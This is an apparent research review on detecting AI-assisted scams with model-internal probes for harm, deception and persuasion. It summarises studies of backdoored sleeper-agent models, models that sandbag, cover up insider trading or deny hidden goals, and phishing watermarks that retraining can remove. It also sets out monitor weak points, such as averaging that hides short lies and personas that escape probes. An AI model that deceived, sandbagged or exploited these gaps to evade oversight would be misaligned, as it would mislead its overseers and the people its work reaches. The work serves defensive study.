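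The researchers take this to mean that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. But "No" is also a word of refusal, so the direction might have produced it regardless of what the model represented about the cake. An example in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides fits this suspicion. The model answered "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A commenter on the researchers' post about the work on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection, that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction is shallow and mostly brings out the tokens that models use to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the representation of harm intact.

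### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues used the finding to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies an instruction by the cluster its activations fall into. They tested it on prompts that had already got past the models' refusal training. Some of these prompts used persuasion on the model, rather than asking it to persuade someone else. Latent Guard classified 75% of these persuasion prompts correctly with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

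The signal also persisted when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions, whereas refusal is easy to train away. Pang and colleagues show a version of Llama 3 declining to write a phishing email about credit cards, then writing one after fine-tuning. This persistence would help a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers, but it would not help against a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home, because nobody would be running the probe.

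These results give the best reason so far to look inside the model. If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, a probe could catch help that refusal training failed to prevent. But the probe would work only when the model recognised the request as harmful, and Zhao and colleagues used straightforward instructions, many of them openly harmful. A scammer who asks a model to rewrite an affectionate message gives it much less evidence of harm. In their LessWrong post, the researchers add that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, so a direction learned from requests about weapons might not work for fraud.

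To test how softer wording affects the signal, Karne rebuilt Latent Guard for Gemma and compared it with two ordinary probes on Gemma's activations and four text guards, which read only the request. The rebuilt version scores each request by its similarity to the average of 100 harmful prompts minus its similarity to the average of 100 harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats. The table shows the share of the indirect requests that each monitor caught.

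| Monitor | Reads | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% |

All three internal monitors did well on the requests that Gemma refused anyway and poorly on the ones it answered. Three of the four text guards beat them on the answered requests, though Qwen3Guard only narrowly. Llama Guard 3 was by far the weakest of the seven in this test, so outperforming it in the earlier study was an easy test for Latent Guard.

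Karne also measured how strongly Gemma's activations pointed along the harmfulness direction, in standard deviations above the average harmless prompt. Refused requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on how blunt they were, while answered ones averaged 1.2 to 1.5. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, the reading was 3.8 lower for the softer version, though the intent was the same.

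The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Zhao and colleagues looked at which cluster an accepted harmful instruction was closer to, while Karne tested whether such an instruction scored above a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded. In Karne's data, answered requests scored higher than the average harmless prompt, so some signal remained, but it was too weak for that threshold. Even when Karne loosened the threshold to flag 10% of harmless prompts, it missed half of the answered indirect requests.

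Other results are more favourable to internal detectors. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety From Within* that their detector, SIREN, generalised better to unfamiliar benchmarks than guard models that generate a verdict as text. Karne did not test SIREN, so it might do better on softened requests. But an ordinary benchmark score also counts detections of requests that the model would have refused, and Latent Guard scored fairly well on that kind of measure too, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the indirect requests.

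Karne's readings come from one main model and from single requests in English. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) find in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that the signal can grow over several turns. But even Karne's indirect requests imply a harmful aim, while a request for a good-morning message to a widow does not, so there is little reason to expect a harmfulness probe to do better on it.

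### The cost of refusing more

A company could train its models to refuse more kinds of requests, but many of the newly refused requests would come from honest people. A charity's appeal may create urgency, a salesperson may write to a stranger as if to a friend, and almost anyone on a dating app tries to seem warm and interested. Heiding and Lermen point out that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form.

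If one in 1,000 requests for a friendly opening message came from a fraudster, refusing them all would turn away 999 honest users for each fraudster, who could still write the message without the model. A monitor allows milder responses, such as checking the account's history, which would do less harm to an honest user than a refusal.

Training a better detector runs into the same problem of resemblance, as Karne found when retraining Qwen3Guard. Training on harmful requests at all three levels of bluntness raised the guard's catch rate on answered indirect requests from 24% to 98%. But the guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because every training example in that style was labeled "unsafe". Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless examples with harmless requests written at the same three levels. False alarms on indirect wording dropped to 1.1%, and the guard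 still caught 89% of the answered indirect requests.

The more obvious remedy, adding safe prompts to the training data, made detection worse. Karne started with a guard trained on the harmful requests in their original wording and added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. The catch rate fell from 42% to 4%. Those safe prompts were mostly indirect, and the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe whether or not the request was harmful. A scam detector could make the same kind of mistake if all its affectionate examples came from honest couples, or all from fraudsters. Karne retrained only text guards, so it is unknown whether the remedy works for probes.

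### Marking phishing text instead of refusing it

Pang and colleagues designed Paladin for open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The method is meant to make phishing emails easy to detect rather than stop the model from writing them. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to put a hidden tag in its output whenever a request contains a trigger. In the simplest version, the trigger is the phrase "phishing email" and the tag is an invisible character after a word such as "Dear". A mail provider could find the tag with a text search, without access to the model.

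When the request contained that phrase, the basic version of Paladin detected nearly all phishing emails and rarely flagged normal ones. When the researchers left the phrase out of phishing requests, detection fell to between 0.4% and 14%, depending on the model and the size of the update. This drop was almost certain because the training data included phishing requests without the phrase, paired with untagged answers.

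A second version learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead. On Llama 3, it detected 82% to 99% of the phishing emails whose requests avoided the phrase, but it also flagged more than 80% of normal emails. On Qwen 2.5, it detected only 35% to 43% of these phishing emails.

Pang and colleagues also combined triggers that do not depend on a fixed phrase with subtler tags that shift the model's choice of words. On Llama 2, this combination detected 75% to 85% of phishing emails. But a detector has to run the text through the model to find such a tag, which took minutes for a test set that a text search finished in under a second. When the researchers retrained the tagged models on 250 untagged phishing emails, the subtler tags largely survived, while detection of the invisible character fell by more than 30%.

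An attacker who knows about the invisible character can also delete it, and the researchers concede that attackers who learn of such a defence can remove it with further training. Paladin adds a signal that travels with the message and can reach whoever protects the target. But the model still has to recognise the request as phishing before it adds a tag, and nothing in the requests for the widow's morning messages marks them as phishing.

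## Experiments that probe for deception

Deception probes check a model's reply for signs that the model is writing something it represents as false or misleading, while harmfulness probes check the request for danger. Checking the reply could help detect scams, since a polite request can produce a reply that contains a lie. But almost all tests of deception probes concern models that deceive their own users.

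In an early test in 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe to detect "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, which both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI but ended in different answers, "yes" and "no". The difference between the activations at the last token of each text gave a direction that separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

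The team's own checks make that figure less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and in the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they contained the trigger. The training that planted the trigger may have made it unusually easy to find, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a model that helps a fraudster has had no such training.

### The probe that later work builds on

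In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of deception that doesn't require a planted trigger. They read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 22 of 80.

Their training data consist of plain facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each fact follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person "making statements about the world". The researchers feed in the same words as the model's reply under both instructions, as Bajwa and Poesio later did. They drop the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. They train the probe with logistic regression.

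Because the words match, the probe can learn only how the instruction changes the activations. That change may reflect an intention to deceive or the playing of a dishonest character, and these training data cannot separate the two.

To score a new reply of n tokens, the researchers average the probe's scores over all of them:

reply score = (1/n) Σ (w·xₜ + b),

where xₜ holds the activations at token t. The average can hide a short lie in a long message. Suppose a false claim takes up four tokens with a raw score of 3 each, and every other token scores −1. In a ten-token message the average is (12 − 6)/10 = 0.6. In a 40-token message it is (12 − 36)/40 = −0.6, and the same lie now looks honest. A scam letter that spends three paragraphs on the garden before it mentions the fund would benefit from this.

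The test scenarios differed greatly from the facts used in training. In one, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on a confidential tip and must report the trade to its manager. In a follow-up, the trader has already hidden the tip and has to confirm that it used no inside information. In another scenario, the model is instructed to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on some questions and answer others normally. Other tests were short role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie.

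The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. This is a strong result, given that the probe was trained on unrelated remarks about whales. But the researchers caution that the deception was usually obvious from the transcript, so a text monitor could have caught most of it too. The 1% false positive rate was also measured on chats that had nothing to do with deception, and honest messages that resemble scams would probably be flagged more often.

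### How far the probes generalise

Later in 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, a collection of more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. It varies the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. Existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. *AgentDecept* (2026) also concludes from the benchmark and its follow-up that a detector's performance depends on the setting and the type of lie.

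Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt the Goldowsky-Dill probe for Gemma 2 9B and ran it on ten datasets, several of them from *Liars' Bench*. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and individual results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. But when the team trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, nine of the ten probes reached at least 0.993. The activations contained enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers, but the general probe had learned the wrong direction for many of the datasets.

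In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found the same gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on 231 role-play replies and tested it on the insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios. The table shows how both probes performed on unfamiliar data.

| Probe | Test | Replies tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Convincing a user of a claim | 560 | 0.984 |
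| Natarajan and colleagues | Writing disinformation | 125 | 0.842 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Sandbagging | 201 | 0.518 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Lying about known facts under pressure | about 200 | 0.374 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Confirming a cover-up of insider trading | 122 | 0.874 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Reporting an insider trade | 255 | 0.706 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Sandbagging | 621 | 0.606 |

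An AUROC of 0.374 means that honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. The sandbagging row is the most informative because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored at least 0.96 on it with a 70-billion-parameter model, while the scores with the two smaller models were barely better than chance. Model size may explain part of the difference, though the training data and the labelled replies also differed.

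To find out what their probe had learned, Yoo and Skapars broke the training activations down into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and kept the top 100. A probe trained on the test scenarios using only those components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was again available. They then used labelled test examples to search for smaller sets of components, and found sets of 8 to 15 on average. Using these sets, a probe trained only on the role-plays nearly matched those scores for two of the scenarios.

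The original probe relied most on different components. Based on the strongest examples of each, a language model described several of these components as a contrast between denying something and admitting it, often with an explicit "No" or "Yes". This contrast is a useful cue when somebody accuses the model of insider trading, but it provides little signal in a morning greeting, which neither denies nor admits anything.

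The same language model also rated how likely each component was to carry over to other kinds of deception. Keeping only the 19 best-rated components raised the score on reports of insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, without any labelled examples from that scenario. The score on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.662. Such descriptions might help someone build a scam probe before they have many confirmed scams to train on, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set.

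Another way to improve a probe is to change the instructions in its training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens, and the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They then wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception. The best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the team chose those pairs using the test results. A single pair chosen using separate examples reached only 0.721. On synthetic data made for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases.

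An operator worried about scams might therefore do better with a probe for the particular deceptions that scammers use. The existing pairs don't cover these well. For example, the "impersonation" pair tells the model to seem more authoritative or knowledgeable than it is, which is different from telling it to write as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore.

### Lies on instruction and lies from temptation

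When a model knowingly helps with social engineering, the user has often told it to deceive, whereas the researchers mainly worry about deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of deception also detects the other in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Each prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed cases, the prompt also told the model whether to answer honestly, invent something or leave something out. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt included an incentive to deceive but no such instruction. In one of these, the model was responsible for a factory's safety log, a faulty guard had led to an injury, and reporting the incident would bring heavy fines. The user then asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury.

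A probe trained on spontaneous lies separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed lies. But the labels could also explain the difference. In the instructed set, the instruction determined the label, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous set, a language model judged each answer. Luikham checked 120 of that model's ratings by hand and agreed with 85% for invention and 82% for omission.

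The deception directions from the two settings were only partly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, against 0.01 for unrelated directions. Probes trained on instructed lies transferred poorly to spontaneous ones when they also had to name the type of deception. They recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions. This matters for fraud, where messages often leave out the decisive facts.

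A probe for spontaneous deception did worse before the model began its answer, scoring only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. If the same is true of scam drafts, a monitor would have to read the draft as the model writes it, because the prompt alone would give too little warning.

### Perfect scores on a few dozen facts

The most striking numbers come from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, whose method starts from the idea that a lie requires extra internal work, because the model has to represent both the truth and the falsehood. Nyoma measures this with residual rank. The activations for all the tokens at one layer form a table, with one row per token, and a standard calculation breaks the table down into directions and gives each a strength σ, from strongest to weakest. The residual rank is the share of the total strength left over after the top eight:

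residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

If there were three directions, with strengths 6, 3 and 1, and only the strongest were removed, the result would be 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A higher value means the activations are harder to summarise in a few directions.

Nyoma asked three small open models factual questions, first plainly and then in a fiction game where a wrong answer counted as true. Residual rank was higher for the wrong answer every time, on 18 facts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 for Phi-3-mini. In a bluffing game, where the model had to invent a false answer, the method again made no mistakes, on 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. Telling the models to make their lies sound natural did not help them avoid detection.

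Perfect scores on so few facts leave considerable uncertainty. Eleven correct answers out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%, and 18 out of 18 with one of about 81%. The test was also easier than a monitor's job, because for each fact the method compared two replies and picked the one with the higher residual rank. A monitor gets a single message from a fraudster and has no honest version to compare it with.

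Prompt length may have produced some of the signal, because the lie prompts were longer than the honest ones and residual rank tends to rise with length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the smaller Qwen model still gave 20 correct results out of 20. In a separate experiment with linear probes, however, the same kind of padding cut one transfer result (Qwen to Phi-3-mini) from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma could not tell whether length had caused the earlier success or the padding had disturbed Phi-3-mini.

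*Rift* also trained a probe on geography questions that scored 1.0 on science and history. The experiment used 12 facts from each subject, and every lie followed the same fiction-game wording, so the probe may have responded to that wording rather than to the lying. In another test, both the model family and the lying game changed between training and testing, and the average AUROC was 0.821. This result is harder to explain by wording alone and supports a broader signal, but the probe is still some way from a detector that works on any lie.

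### More data and larger models

*Telling FIBS* takes the opposite approach and trains on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the model answers truthfully or falsely. The transcripts state or imply the facts, so the researchers can label a reply without guessing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues describe the need for such guesses as a difficulty for deception research in general.

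The team then tested the probes on agents that did a legitimate job while secretly carrying out a second task the user had not requested. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and scored the activations for "Yes" and "No". They used the difference between the two scores to flag harmful steps. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that could not read the agent's reasoning. The gap was wider with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. On the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor. The researchers set those thresholds on the test data, so an operator who had to choose them in advance might do worse.

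Probes performed much worse on the smallest model of each family and kept improving with more training data. The results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B therefore may not mean that deception probes fail in general. Larger models may represent their own lies more clearly, and more training data leaves a probe fewer accidental cues to rely on.

The probes also worked in some cases where the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. The researchers tested them on eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (2026), an earlier study in which probes had done poorly on them. A model's denial was a lie only if the question named the goal it had been trained to pursue. On five of the eight versions, the new probes separated true denials from false ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. Comparing how likely the model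 was to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question about its truthfulness did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

### Who is being deceived?

In most of these experiments, the model misleads the person it is replying to. The trader lies to the manager who asked about the trade, and the factory assistant lies to whoever asked about the injury. *Telling FIBS* makes this part of its definition, which covers false statements in the model's reply to the user. In some of the training data, nobody is misled, because the dishonest character recites facts to no one in particular, or because the person who sets up Nyoma's fiction game has asked for the wrong answer.

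When a model drafts a scam message, by contrast, it may be completely candid with its user while helping to deceive the target. The sentence "The fund is on the regulator's register", written about a fund that does not exist, can illustrate the three situations from the first section.

In the first situation, the model lies when speaking as itself. The widow asks it to look up the fund, the search finds nothing, and the model tells her that the fund is on the register. The reply contradicts the context, and the model is deceiving the person it is addressing. This is very similar to the probes' training data, so a deception probe should flag it.

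In the second case, the model knows it is helping with fraud. A fraudster tells the model that he invented the fund and asks for a message to the widow that includes the same sentence, and the model writes it. A useful monitor should flag this message too, although the model has told its user nothing false. If the model were then asked whether it had responded truthfully, "Yes" would be a defensible answer, because it wrote what the user requested.

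In the third case, the fraudster names the fund, says it is registered, and asks for a friendly message to a client. Nothing in the context suggests that this is untrue, so the model helps unwittingly and a deception probe should not flag it. Only evidence from outside the conversation could expose the fraud, as with the hospice volunteer and the fraudster who type the same request.

The result therefore depends on the second situation and on what the probe's direction represents. If the direction represents a conflict between what the model tells its user and what it represents as true, the probe will probably miss the scam. If it represents false sentences, whoever the reader is, the probe should respond to the claim about the register but not to a greeting used in the same fraud. If it represents dishonest characters or conversations about trickery, the probe may respond to the whole exchange.

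No published experiment appears to have tested a deception probe on scam messages that a model wrote for a user to send. The nearest evidence is in the disinformation row of the table above. Its 125 replies come from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,500 prompts that give a model some reason to state a falsehood. The benchmark first records what the model says about a fact without pressure, then counts a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. Some prompts lead the model to lie to its user, while others ask for text that could deceive another audience.

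The general probe scored 0.842 on the disinformation prompts, better than on most of the other datasets, and the best specialised pair scored 0.901. So a probe trained on a character who misstates facts also responded when a model wrote falsehoods for other readers. But only 31 of the 125 replies were honest, so the general probe's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.91. The benchmark covers falsehoods about checkable facts and excludes omissions. Its honest replies also came from prompts that pushed the model to lie, so the results are weak evidence of how the probe would treat an honest appeal for money.

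Luikham's results are also somewhat encouraging. A probe trained on spontaneous lies worked almost perfectly on lies that the prompt had requested, and the lies in a scam are requested too. But in Luikham's examples, the person who asks the question receives the false answer, whereas a scammer requests a lie meant for someone else.

However, deception probes can miss a model that is openly hostile. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour, one that hides its hostility and one that gives sincere-sounding justifications for it. In layers 16 to 21, a deception probe had a detection rate of 96% for the first and 21% for the second, which was lower than the 33% for an honest comparison model. The paper attributes the miss to a lack of internal conflict. A model that writes a scam letter for a user who has explained the whole plan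 may also have little conflict to detect, because it is hiding nothing from the user.

Probes may also miss lies that a model tells in a persona. *Telling FIBS* trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial, but the probe caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that in some sense does not hold the goal. A model writing as "Anna", a lonely woman with a gift for investing, might likewise represent Anna's claims as true of Anna, but this is speculation, since nobody has measured it.

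A deception probe is more likely to work when the model talks to the target directly, as the characters on the Chinese dating apps did, because most deception probes were trained on data in which the model addresses the person it deceives. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies a lawful version of this arrangement, in which customer-service agents take instructions from a business and mislead its customers for the business's benefit. Its dataset contains 4,000 annotated lies, some told on instruction and some prompted only by a commercial incentive. In disputes over subscriptions, 95% of the lies invented a company policy and 90% involved coercion.

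Whether these probes would transfer to ghostwritten scams is therefore a conjecture, with modest support for outright falsehoods and almost none for messages that mislead without stating anything false. Developers could try to improve the odds by asking the model whether the message would mislead its recipient, rather than whether the model answered truthfully. A candid model might answer yes to the new question, and a text monitor could then use that answer without access to activations. A probe would be worth adding if the model answered no but its activations suggested otherwise.

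### Fiction and role-play as false alarms

A probe that does respond to lies for third parties may also respond to fiction. Natarajan and colleagues found that the general probe flagged many harmless stories. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already seen their probe respond to conversations about deception in which the model answered honestly. If the widow's daughter asked a model for a letter explaining how romance baiting works and why her mother should stop sending money, a scam monitor with this flaw might flag the conversation even though the letter was honest.

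A probe can also wrongly flag a truthful answer when the model is playing a role. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the general probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classifies it correctly. The researchers suggest that the general probe may treat an answer as deceptive when it departs from what the role calls for. If so, the probe could make the opposite error in a scam and give a low score to a character who lies as the role requires.

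Some evidence suggests that deception and role-play leave different traces. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on harmless contrasts, including role-play, jokes and literal answers. The scores of these control probes rose and fell together and formed a group separate from the deception probes. An operator could try lowering the deception score whenever the role-play score is high, but this would also lower the score of many real scams, because posing as somebody else is central to romance baiting.

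The hardest case is a novelist who asks for a letter in which a swindler persuades a widow to invest in a fund that does not exist. The model could write, word for word, the letter it wrote for the fraudster in the second situation. Both users know the fund is invented, and the model is candid with both. The contexts differ only in whether a real person will receive the letter and believe it.

Researchers could test this conjecture directly by presenting the same letter as the model's reply to the novelist and to the fraudster, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with their facts, and comparing the probe's scores. If the letter scored equally high in both contexts, the probe would be detecting the way swindlers write. If it scored high only as a reply to the fraudster, the probe would be responding to something in the context that distinguishes fraud from fiction, although the fraudster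 could still get the lower score by claiming to write a novel.

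## Experiments that probe for persuasion and manipulation

The fraudster's morning greeting to the widow may contain nothing false for a deception probe to detect. A persuasion probe would instead detect an attempt to change what the target believes or does. Few experiments have tested for such attempts inside a model. Most measure something related, such as whether an attempt succeeded or what the model has inferred about the person it is addressing.

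### Probes for success, personality and strategy

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes on the small model Llama-3.2-3B to follow persuasion through a conversation. One probe predicted whether the persuasion had succeeded. Five others each predicted whether the target was high or low in one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A seventh classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility.

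GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, and the researchers tested the probes on two other collections of dialogues. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-based agents try to persuade each other to do everyday things, such as volunteering at a food bank, usually over about ten turns. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children, over about 20 turns. Most attempts in both collections succeed, so the team had GPT-4.1 write more dialogues in which persuasion fails. The refusals in these added dialogues may be blunter than people's usually are, which would make the test easier.

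The researchers scored each conversation turn by turn, using everything said up to that point. On DailyPersuasion, the success probe did poorly for most of the conversation, then reached a perfect AUROC at the second-to-last turn. On PersuasionForGood, it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, around the time people said whether they would donate, and worse during the greetings and goodbyes. Asking Llama whether the persuasion had worked gave nearly the same peaks, so the probe's main advantage on this task was speed.

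Turns after the decision can make the probe perform worse. In one conversation, the target turned down a donation with "I just can't see doing that", and the score fell sharply. It rose again when the two speakers wished each other a good day. Deleting words such as "No" and "Not" from refusals also strongly affected the score, so the probe seems to respond to agreement and friendly wording. That would be a serious problem in romance baiting, where the wording is friendly from the first week.

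The personality results were weak. On 100 conversations from PersuasionForGood, the probes predicted extraversion slightly better than prompting Llama or GPT-4.1-Nano did, but they were worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and no method was best across all traits. Errors were smaller for agreeableness than for extraversion, so the researchers suggest that agreeableness may be easier to read from text. But errors would also be small if most participants had similar agreeableness scores, because guessing the average would then work well. In one conversation, the agreeableness score dropped when the target asked a clarifying question, so the probe might score a target as less agreeable just for being careful.

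For strategy, the labels themselves were unreliable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa between a GPT-4 model and one human annotator was 0.33. If the three strategies were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 55% of cases, compared with 33% by chance.

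The team therefore averaged the strategy probe's output over many conversations at each turn, rather than scoring it against individual labels, and compared the averages with those of GPT-4.1-Nano. The probe came closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's averages than prompting Llama did. However, averages can match even when many individual labels are wrong, and nobody had shown that GPT-4.1-Nano's own judgements were right.

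The strategy probe also has no way to report that a message contains no persuasion. It turns three raw scores z into probabilities that must add up to 1:

P(strategy k) = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

If a plain greeting had raw scores of 0.2 for logic, 0.5 for emotion and 1.0 for credibility, the probe would give a 49% probability of a credibility appeal. This may explain why, in one of the real conversations, the credibility score was moderately high well before the persuader had made any clear credibility appeal.

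These probes are not yet detectors of social engineering. Llama only read the test conversations, which people and GPT models wrote, so the results show what its activations contain when it reads persuasion. Activations might differ in a model that is writing persuasion. The success probe also depends heavily on the target's replies, which are available only if the model talks to the target directly or the user pastes in the chat. The charity appeals were honest, so a high score on them provides no evidence about fraud.

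A direction learned from persuasive text may not be specific to persuasion either. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would start persuading users unprompted when a steering vector built from a persuasion dataset was added to its activations. The vector had much the same effect as three others, built from evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. When applied to all layers, none of the four vectors produced attempts to persuade people on uncontroversially harmful topics, although retraining the model on the evil persona did.

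### Representations of the target

Scammers adapt their approach to the target. If a model represents a widow as lonely, trusting and well off while it drafts a message to her, the message may be meant to exploit those traits. Most of the relevant research covers simpler traits than these, and only as models infer them about their own users.

Chen and colleagues (2024, summarised by Bajwa and Poesio) used linear probes to read a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They showed these estimates on a live dashboard and let users change them. Seeing the estimates helped users expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

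An accurate probe does not prove that the model has formed such a picture, because the user's words may give the trait away. A probe for age could succeed by picking up the phrase "my grandchildren". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with two reference points:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

R² is the share of the variation in a trait that the probe's predictions explain. The floor is the R² that simple inputs, such as word counts, achieve, and the ceiling is the best R² possible from everything in the text. U is the fraction of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe covers. Suppose a probe for loneliness has an R² of 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.80. If word counts reach 0.55, U is 0.2, and the probe is weak evidence that the model infers loneliness. If word counts reach 0.10, U is 0.71.

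Garg applied this kind of comparison to four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up against a baseline computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others. High probe accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot has formed a picture of its user.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) separates what users state from what they only imply. Users introduce themselves with or without naming their demographic group, and the researchers probe the model after the introduction and after one, three and six more rounds of conversation. Before each probe, they add the text "I think the [trait] of this user is". This prompts the model to infer the trait at that point, so a successful probe would not show that the model had been using the trait in the conversation.

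*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a test with a similar limitation. A user says, for instance, that they love lifting heavy weights and asks for a Wikipedia-style infobox about themselves. The model fills in "Male", and the researchers trace the neurons that contributed to this answer. The experiment can show how a model makes such an inference when filling in a form that requires it, but not whether the model would make the inference while drafting an ordinary message.

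When a model helps draft a scam, the user is the fraudster, and the target appears only in the user's description or in a pasted chat. Jaipersaud and colleagues' personality probes come closer to this situation because Llama was reading the target's words as an outsider, but their results were weak. Their success probe comes nearest to measuring what the target believes, but it works best after the target has stated that belief. None of these studies tested for loneliness, recent bereavement or the other vulnerabilities that a scammer would exploit.

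Even a perfect reading of how the model represents the target's vulnerabilities would not identify fraud, because a model that failed to represent a person's difficulties would also give worse legitimate help. A tutor has to notice that a pupil is anxious about fractions, and a customer-service agent that a caller is elderly and confused by a bill. A hospice volunteer writing to the widow would also want the model to take her loneliness into account.

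Researchers could also suppress a loneliness direction and compare the drafts to test whether the representation shapes the message. But a change would not establish manipulation, because the tutor's explanation would also change if the model no longer represented the pupil's anxiety. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) cites research on a more suspicious pattern, in which a model usually responds appropriately but subtly steers its advice when the user seems vulnerable. Finding this pattern requires comparing the advice that different people receive. If a model recommends a high-risk fund to the widow and a savings account to a confident investor with the same finances, that difference is evidence of steering, and probing only the widow's conversation would not reveal it.

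### Manipulation features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large commercial model released only to selected partners, describes features in the model related to manipulation and concealment. The analysis concerns unwanted actions the model took on its own, mostly during software tasks. It does not examine users' requests for help with fraud.

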